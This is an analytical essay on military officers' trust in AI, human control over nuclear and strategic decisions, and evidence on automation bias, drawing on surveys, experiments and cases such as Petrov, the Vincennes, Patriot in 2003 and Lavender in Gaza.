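None of these studies surveyed commanders in combat. The cadets were not yet officers, the war-college students answered in peacetime, and the DEVCOM soldiers had come from exercises or filled in an online form. Many of the air controllers had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, but they too were judging scenarios. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

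It is hard to say whether combat would make respondents favor human control more or less. The controllers wanted a pilot overhead more when the danger was high, which suggests that fear strengthens the wish for a human. But a commander who has already lost six people that day might send in any machine that could take the place of a seventh. Commanders are also held responsible for the result, and a survey can't measure how much that affects their decisions, because respondents don't risk a court martial.

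Troops' requests in war are another kind of evidence. A rebuttal to Macdonald and Schneider on the national security site War on the Rocks cited a commander who described endless demand for Predator and Reaper drones during the battle to retake Raqqa from Islamic State, when other aircraft were available. It argued that the survey might already be out of date. The commander's remark came from an air force news release, which was unlikely to include a complaint. Demand for an aircraft also reflects more than trust. A controller who would rather have an A-10 may still ask for a Reaper because the Reaper can stay overhead long after an A-10 must leave to refuel.

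## Why might commanders keep humans in charge of strategy and nuclear weapons?

A commander who accepts an autonomous drone on the battlefield can still have good reasons to keep machines from deciding on war and peace. Strategy offers few past cases to learn from, the adversary reacts, the goals are political, and mistakes may be impossible to undo. There is less evidence that officers actually reason this way, since the main experiment on their trust in "strategic" AI described something closer to a battlefield weapon. Some scholars also argue that removing the human has advantages for nuclear threats.

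### Why strategy is harder to automate

Engineers can train an image classifier on millions of pictures of trucks and count its mistakes, but they don't have comparable data for nuclear war. The only nuclear attacks in history took place in August 1945, against a country that had no nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, list this lack of data among the dangers of automating nuclear systems. Engineers therefore can't give commanders an error rate like the one that persuaded most people in the experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues to accept the safer drone. Rivals can't predict how an untested system will behave either, and may prepare for the worst, which is bad for strategic stability.

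Human leaders lack experience too, since no president has fought a nuclear war against another nuclear power. The shortage of cases means nobody can demonstrate that machines are better at strategy than people, though it doesn't show that people are better. A cautious officer might want such a demonstration before handing anything over to machines.

An adversary's reactions make prediction even harder. A rival government watches what the other side does, guesses at its intentions and changes its own plans, perhaps with the help of its own AI. If both sides automate their responses, they could escalate before anyone understands what is happening. In 2010 automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could reverse the destruction of a city. American and Chinese security experts have warned that an AI system interfering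 with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

Political goals are also hard to write down as instructions. In 1962 Kennedy wanted the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, but he also wanted to avoid a war and keep the confidence of America's allies. The settlement included a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Software designed only to find the best way to destroy the missiles would not have produced that option. A modern language model might well suggest it, so the example is only a weak argument against taking advice from machines. But someone still has to decide how much risk of nuclear war to accept to remove the missiles, and no test can show that a machine's answer is correct. Lushenko regards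 the willingness to sacrifice lives and money for national aims as a moral judgment that only a country's leaders can make. Leaders can also settle for less than they wanted, which is how many crises end, whereas a system with a fixed objective might keep escalating for as long as escalation served that objective.

Finally, some errors are irreversible. An army can ground a drone that hits the wrong truck before it kills more people, but it can't recall a ballistic missile, so even a very low rate of mistaken launches is hard to accept. Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an automatic launch system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing by mistake in any year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 36 percent (1 − 0.999^450, where 450 is nine states times 50 years).

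Experience also could not establish that a system was even that safe. By a common rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the annual risk is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 years of faultless service. Designers could run trials much faster in simulation, but only for the kinds of false alarm they had thought of.

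By the same rule, about 80 years without a mistaken nuclear launch under human control shows only that the annual risk for the whole world has probably been below 4 percent. That record is reassuring, but it doesn't come close to proving that people are safe enough. A state that fears losing its missiles may also fire them on a doubtful warning, whether a human or an AI is in charge.

### Wargames in place of experience

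Armed forces use wargames to make up for experience they lack, and language models could play thousands of them cheaply. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, tested whether the models behave like the human players they would replace. Human experts and language models played the same two-move simulation of a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest.

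Aggressiveness varied between models and depended on the set-up. In one version the researchers had a model simulate a discussion among the players, and in another they told it to state the team's actions directly. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

The models date from early 2024 or before, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Better models might match the experts more closely, but this wouldn't make their advice right. Nobody knows which moves would have prevented the imaginary war, so a model that disagreed with the experts half the time could have been better or worse than them. The models' sensitivity to the set-up is a more practical worry, because a commander could get more aggressive advice just because an aide phrased the request differently.

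Human players aren't reliably cautious either. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series of crisis games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. Some groups could hack the opponent's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

### What nearly a hundred officers trusted

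Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* investigates what makes officers trust AI in strategic decisions. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read nine descriptions of a new military AI system and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each description combined nine features: the system's platform, purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, the rules governing it, and which other country had it.

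In this design, called a conjoint experiment, a computer picks the level of each feature at random. An officer might read about a precise, fully autonomous aircraft that carries out strikes and kills no more than two civilians, and then about an unregulated system in space that relays communications. Over hundreds of ratings the other features roughly even out, so the researcher can compare average trust in very precise systems with average trust in moderately precise ones. The officers also had to weigh several considerations at once, as they would in a real decision. A poll that asks only about human control can't show how much of another feature people would give up for it.

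| Change in the AI system | Effect on trust | Average trust after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 | 0.47 |
| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 | 0.70 |
| Full autonomy replaces partial human control | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 | 0.67 |
| Intelligence collection replaces strikes | +0.07 | 0.68 |
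| Contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 | 0.67 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, more than three times that of full autonomy. They were the only feature in the table that pushed average trust below 0.5, the neutral point. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale, so the officers still trusted them slightly more than they distrusted them.

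Maximum precision raised the officers' trust slightly more than full autonomy lowered it. Autonomy lowered trust more when the weapon was used for strikes, by 0.12, but this was still about as much as precision raised it. If these effects simply add up, the officers would trust a very precise autonomous weapon about as much as a moderately precise one under partial human control. The public made a similar tradeoff in the drone experiment. The officers also didn't want as much human control as possible, since they trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control between human and machine.

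Some of the officers' written comments were much sterner than their ratings. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." This is compatible with the ratings, which measured whether officers expected the AI to perform well, not whether they would let it decide.

Lushenko emphasises the effect of international regulation, but trust was almost as high under American regulation, at 0.66, and the difference was not statistically significant. The officers apparently wanted some rules and cared less about who wrote them. Earlier research on the American public had found no such effect from regulation. Lushenko suggests that outside approval may help shield commanders from blame, which could explain why regulation matters more to officers than to civilians.

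The sample was small. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's first account of the results, which the Modern War Institute at West Point published in January 2024. Those ratings contain less information than they would if each came from a different officer, and these officers were also a convenience sample. They did answer consistently, with 87 percent of answers matching when Lushenko repeated a scenario at the end of the survey.

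A month later, nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes took the same survey. They trusted AI more than the officers did, and they were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. Future commanders may therefore demand less precision than today's, unless seeing the effects of inaccurate weapons makes the cadets more cautious.

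### From the battlefield to the war room

The 2024 account, which Brookings reprinted as *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), is about trust in AI on the battlefield, while the 2026 article is about trust in AI for strategic decisions. They evidently use the same data, because the month, the colleges and the nine features match, and some of the officers' comments are nearly identical.

The scenario fits the battlefield description better. Officers had to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a peer adversary. They read about aircraft, strikes and soldiers saved, but not about strategic decisions, such as a president choosing between a blockade and an invasion. Precision, which had one of the largest effects, has no clear meaning for strategic advice, since nobody can count how often a recommendation to negotiate is a false positive.

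Lushenko argues that the results should apply at every level of war. Senior officers have to turn single fights into campaigns and campaigns into political results, so they may judge AI by the same criteria throughout. Lushenko adds that scholars who disagree could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. This would be worth doing, because officers in Lushenko's own survey of four kinds of AI warfare judged tactical and strategic systems differently. What makes them trust a drone may not make them trust an AI adviser. The nine-feature experiment is therefore useful evidence about new weapons and sensors, but weak evidence about AI in strategic decisions.

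Lushenko suggests that the findings may hold in other countries, citing *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that senior British officers use similar criteria for AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions. But that study is about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's physical or mental abilities beyond the normal range. Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel about ethical principles such as informed consent, privacy and necessity. Some AI aids might count as augmentation, but opinions about enhancing soldiers are a poor guide to whether a general would take a computer's advice on going to war.

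*AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a British study based partly on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI, is closer to the subject. It identifies technological limits and legal accountability as obstacles to using AI in command decisions, and predicts that AI will change how headquarters work and how officers see their profession. But it too deals with battlefield command, so direct evidence on strategy remains scarce.

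### The false alarm of September 1983

Advocates of human control over nuclear weapons often cite the night of September 26, 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, concluded that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors as a real attack. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five.

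Petrov was right, but it is less certain that he prevented a war. His superiors might also have doubted the warning, and Schwartz and Horowitz write only that a report could have led them to order immediate retaliation. The case does show what a person can contribute, since Petrov drew on an idea of how a war would begin, which the system was not built to take into account.

People were a poorer safeguard elsewhere in the Soviet system. A computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their suspicions, so its estimates reflected their bias. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that this bias contributed to another scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

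AI could reduce false alarms because it can process far more sensor data in a few minutes than a person can. Earlier, more accurate warnings would also give leaders more time to think. This is the best argument that AI could strengthen strategic stability, and leaders could use AI this way without giving up human control. Cox and Williams, two of the more optimistic scholars whom Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, still want a human in the loop for the targeting and use of nuclear weapons.

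A better system could also make the human less useful. An officer who had seen the computer give correct readings for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it when it failed, and automation bias might lead the next person in Petrov's position to pass on a false alarm.

### Threats that nobody can take back

The main strategic argument for automating a nuclear launch is that it can make a threat more believable. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is threatening something close to suicide, so the other side may not believe it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One way to win is to throw the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver. An automatic launch system might have the same effect, because a computer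 would launch even if retaliation would destroy its own country, unless someone had programmed it not to.

The Soviet Union built something similar, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once activated, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker, so even Dead Hand left the last step to a person. In 2019 the American analysts Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own, because faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond to an attack.

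Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument about credibility in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The first version of the story did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, Putin threatened to launch at least one if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants read that Putin had given the order to the Russian military, and others that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically.

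The explicit threat had a clear effect even before automation came into it. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 percent, and the share willing to cross Putin's line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The effect of adding automation was less consistent:

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
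|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear effect (39.1 against 38.5 percent) |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accidental launch seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear effect (28.2 against 26.3 percent) |

Of the three experiments, only the first told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made automation especially vivid. The politicians, who saw both kinds of threat in random order, are the most relevant group because they have more influence over government decisions. Automation did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely, but it did make some of them more willing to back down. The nine-point difference amounts to only about ten of the 117 members.

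Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this odd combination. The members may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented machine. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, but under either one, automation could help a country that makes nuclear threats, even if its rivals don't find the threats more credible.

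That advantage would be harder to get in reality. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on. A real rival would have to work out whether the software had a hidden override, and a government would have a strong reason to keep one while denying it. Throwing out the steering wheel is a good signal because the other driver can see it happen, but a rival could not see a government remove an override from its code.

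A commander would also face the system's risks once a crisis began. A false alarm like the one in 1983 could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent, and if both sides automated, neither could back down. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are no reason for states to adopt such systems. But the results do show why a rival might be tempted to, so it is not enough to say that no sane government would do this.

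### What governments have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that experts from the two countries have since proposed safeguards that build on this principle. Schwartz and Horowitz also list Britain and France among the states with policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command. They do not list Russia, which inherited Dead Hand.

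These promises are political and fairly easy to abandon. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania research centre that Horowitz directs, notes that governments readily disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The wider outlook for arms control is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House still thinks AI may be one of the more promising subjects for an agreement. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so rules written now would stay relevant for longer than the pace of AI research suggests.

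The principle also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. A president could keep sole authority to order a launch while software interpreted the radar data, estimated the enemy's intentions and ranked the options. Some of this is already happening. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of interpreting vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that the speed of AI may weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the final decision.

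The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One might be a second warning source that doesn't depend on the same software, so that a president could check an alarm as well as approve a response. Another might be a minimum decision time, but that would be very hard to guarantee because a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than fifteen minutes.

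## Do people who want human control exercise it well?

People in experiments often exercise control poorly. When a robot's random guess about whether a target was an enemy differed from their own answer, most people switched to the robot's. West Point cadets did better on a different task, resisting most of a machine's bad advice, though it is hard to say how much their training helped. Real crews have fired by mistake, sometimes because a machine was wrong and sometimes even though its data were right.

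A person who approves strikes makes them safer only by catching the machine's errors. Someone who nearly always accepts its recommendations prevents few deaths, though the public can still hold that person responsible.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. The participants lived in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The task had five steps:

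1. Participants learned which features distinguish the two sides' aircraft: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.
2. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right.
3. They then judged ten more, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.
4. After most answers, a teammate offered an opinion. Chance determined whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was correct.
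5. Participants kept their answer or changed it. In about one round in nine no advice came, and the first answer stood.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, an index that combined what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with some and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. If they are right, an army is most prone to automation bias shortly after it adopts a system, when most users have just begun to feel comfortable with it.

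Calling the peak over-reliance is questionable, however, because the study counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, roughly the score expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. One result does support the researchers' reading. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent. But few people were at the top of the index, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

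### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer (summary tables) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer (text) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
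| … when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| … when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| … when the adviser was an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| … when the adviser was human | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an AI | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
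| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an AI | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The article gives two sets of rates for changing an answer and does not explain why. In both, cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often than civilians. The higher set matches the 23 percent that Horowitz and Kahn reported for their whole sample, so it is evidently the share of rounds with advice in which people changed their answer. The lower set is about half as large. Counting the rounds without advice as well would reduce 23 percent only to about 20, so the lower set probably leaves out some of the changes, perhaps those in one of the two blocks of five rounds.

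Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while whether the adviser was human or machine made little difference. Neither factor significantly affected civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' behavior as a sign of calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what they had read. But chance decided whether the advice was correct, so the adviser's supposed level of testing was no guide to its accuracy. Listening to assurances about testing, as the cadets did, is useful only if the assurances are true.

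The best evidence of automation bias is how often participants followed wrong advice. These rates come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

The apparent rates of algorithm aversion, 45.1 and 44.4 percent, are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have also kept rounds in which it agreed. The 702 civilians played 3,510 easier rounds, and about 45 percent of those, or roughly 1,580, had an AI adviser. The analysis includes 1,592 rounds, so it must cover nearly all the rounds with an AI adviser. A participant who answered correctly and kept that answer after the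 AI agreed therefore counts as averse to algorithms.

If the AI was correct in half the rounds, civilians followed its advice to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one about 143 times. Cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one about 20 times. The advice did civilians more harm than good. It may have helped cadets slightly, but the cadets' counts are so small that a slightly uneven split of good and bad advice could reverse that result.

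### Did West Point make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the cadets' better judgment, but accept that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Someone who can see that the wing tip is wrong doesn't need advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill. Some of the civilians also seem not to have tried very hard, since they reached only 52 percent with no time limit.

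The surveys are also hard to compare because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had seen a chatbot confidently state something false. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably not changed much. But the cadets were far more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. Among civilians, those who agreed that it is outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 7. This difference could be due to the survey year as easily as to attending a military academy.

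The study's own regression also gives little evidence that AI education protected the cadets. People with more AI background were not detectably less likely to follow wrong advice, although a linear estimate could miss a rise and fall like the one Horowitz and Kahn found. General attitudes to AI made no detectable difference either. This result is the closest the research comes to comparing people's preferences with their behaviour, and it gives no sign that sceptics supervise a machine better than enthusiasts do.

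A stronger test would have the same cadets do the task before and after a course on AI. Even that would not show how an officer behaves after using one system for years, long enough for complacency to develop.

### When people cannot check the advice

People deferred much more in a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, all marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether the mark had meant enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

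The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67 percent of the time in an online one with 423. In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent, worse than chance, online. The robot's appearance mattered little. People reversed their answers in 65 percent of disagreements even when the machine gave its verdicts in a text box.

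In the aircraft task, the adviser disagreed with participants about half the time. If the higher set of rates is correct and people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, the young civilians changed theirs in about 46 percent of disagreements and the cadets in about 28 percent. Deference was therefore higher in the drone task, but not vastly higher.

Participants also had some reason to defer to the robot. Those who gave way had been less sure of their first answer, and those who took part online rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that it was guessing. The study did not include a human adviser, so people might have deferred to a confident colleague just as much. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task does not imitate real targeting.

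Australian cadets behaved very differently when the evidence stayed in view. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference to the cadets' decisions, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

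The cadets may have ignored the labels because they could look at the stranger's hands, while the people in Holbrook's drone task had only the memory of a picture shown for less than a second. That is a more likely reason than the researchers' warning to the cadets that the labels could be wrong, since Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning and it didn't help. If so, the quality of human control depends heavily on whether the human has evidence that did not come through the machine. An officer who sees only a name and a score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

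Advice can also shift moral judgments that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human changed their choice. Nearly all of those who changed did so again when the adviser then urged them to protect civilians. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds because they were asked repeatedly. Still, many people want a human to decide because they regard killing as a moral choice, and that choice seems to depend a good deal on the most recent advice.

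### The Vincennes in 1988

The Vincennes shootdown is a less clear case of algorithm aversion than Kahn and colleagues imply. They say that the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's Aegis combat system picked up the airliner's civilian transponder signal soon after take-off. But an operator also picked up a military signal from a plane on the ground at the same airfield and wrongly linked it to the airliner. Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of signal, so the civilian one did not rule out a military plane. A sailor checked the flight schedule but failed to find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved different time zones and the plane was late.

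The crew also misread the plane's movements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the official investigation found that they thought it was descending at the speed of a fighter, when Aegis data showed it flying slowly and climbing. The captain ordered two missiles fired at it from nine miles away.

The crew therefore had correct data but reached the wrong conclusion; they did not overrule a system that had identified the plane as an airliner. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing them. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier. People who expect an attack can misread an accurate display however much they trust computers, so training the crew to trust the system might not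 have saved the airliner.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air defence system failed in the opposite way. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account. Hawley, an army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the study of what had gone wrong with its operators.

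The system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready.

A human formally had control of the launch that brought down the F-18. Radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only that they should prepare, but either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher therefore fired, and the interceptor found no missile and hit the F-18.

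Hawley blames the army more than the crews. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the army used less experienced operators, trained them less and taught them to trust the system. Their training consisted largely of fixed drills, with little practice in judging doubtful cases. Hawley had set out the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a human had to confirm the attack, and did.

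### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known recent example and the hardest to judge. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army let officers adopt the system's lists of suspected militants without examining the intelligence behind them. In Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. According to Fortune (2024), the list reportedly reached 37,000 people, and the army knew that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. Fortune could not verify the unnamed sources' accounts.

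If those figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants, and checking that a target was male would have caught few of them. Better checks were possible even with a list that long. Twenty minutes for each name would have taken about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for some 50 officers, so spending only seconds on each would have been the army's choice.

The Israeli army disputes the account. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe Lavender's output as only a preliminary step. They say legal advisers and senior intelligence officers then examined the recommendations, and that the lawyers and the commander sometimes sent them back. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected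 how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests speed took priority over accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

Both accounts can be partly true, since a 20-second check by one officer might have come before a longer review by others. Lavender is not a clear case of automation bias under either account. If the army told officers that they did not need to check, the officers were following orders. If commanders knowingly accepted a 10 percent error rate, they were not misled about the machine's accuracy. In both cases, whoever set the rules exercised the human control that mattered, well before any officer looked at a name.

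### Why people stop checking accurate machines

People supervise a good machine worse than a mediocre one because checking takes effort and helps only when the machine is wrong. An operator whose system errs once in ten outputs will regularly catch mistakes by looking closely. If it errs once in a thousand, the operator will find nothing wrong for days and will sensibly turn to other work. In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

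Boredom makes this worse. The general who asked for the Patriot study described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people who only approve a machine's actions eventually lose the ability to supervise it. They may also pick up its faults. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

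Some invented numbers show what this means for human control as AI improves:

| Situation | Machine errs | Operator misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre machine, alert operator | 10% | 20% of errors | 2% |
| Good machine, inattentive operator | 1% | 80% of errors | 0.8% |
| Good machine deceived by the enemy, inattentive operator | 30% | 80% of errors | 24% |
| The same deception, alert operator | 30% | 20% of errors | 6% |

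In normal conditions the better machine is safer, even though its operator has stopped paying attention. That operator prevents only 0.2 errors in every hundred decisions, whereas the alert operator prevented eight. An army looking at those figures would be tempted to remove the operator. But when the enemy finds a way to fool the machine, the operator is badly needed and has lost the habit of checking.

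Human approval is therefore most effective while AI is immature, which is also when people most want that approval. If a law still requires it twenty years later, people may sign off with much less scrutiny.

### What helps

There is little good evidence on remedies, and most of it does not come from soldiers. The army's changes to Patriot after 2003 come closest to a test in service. Instructors began to use situations like the ones that had led to the shootdowns, and taught crews to check why the system had classified a track as it did. The army also increased oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. But the army did not lengthen training much, and it moved people on before they became truly proficient. As of 2017, similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

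Hawley would give crews long practice on difficult cases so that they learn where the system fails and come to trust it only with experience. That is probably better than a general warning, which did not help Holbrook's participants and may have led the Australian cadets to ignore correct labels as well as wrong ones. But people learn well from experience only if they can tell what went wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a simulated naval battle with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. Players who did badly often blamed the wrong adviser, because they saw the result only after a long series of decisions. Officers who learn weeks later that a strike hit the wrong house would have the same difficulty.

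Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective design measures make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations helped in the Israeli targeting experiments described by Schneier on Security, but the review found that they can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer before seeing the machine's, and this was not enough to prevent misplaced trust either. For moral choices, Tossell and colleagues recommend showing the competing considerations together, so that whatever the adviser says last has less influence.

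Extra alarms meant to help people can overwhelm them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how, before Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, a flurry of warnings made it harder for the pilots to recognise that the plane had stalled. They recommend that armed forces set standards for what users must understand about a system, and require users to requalify when the system changes.

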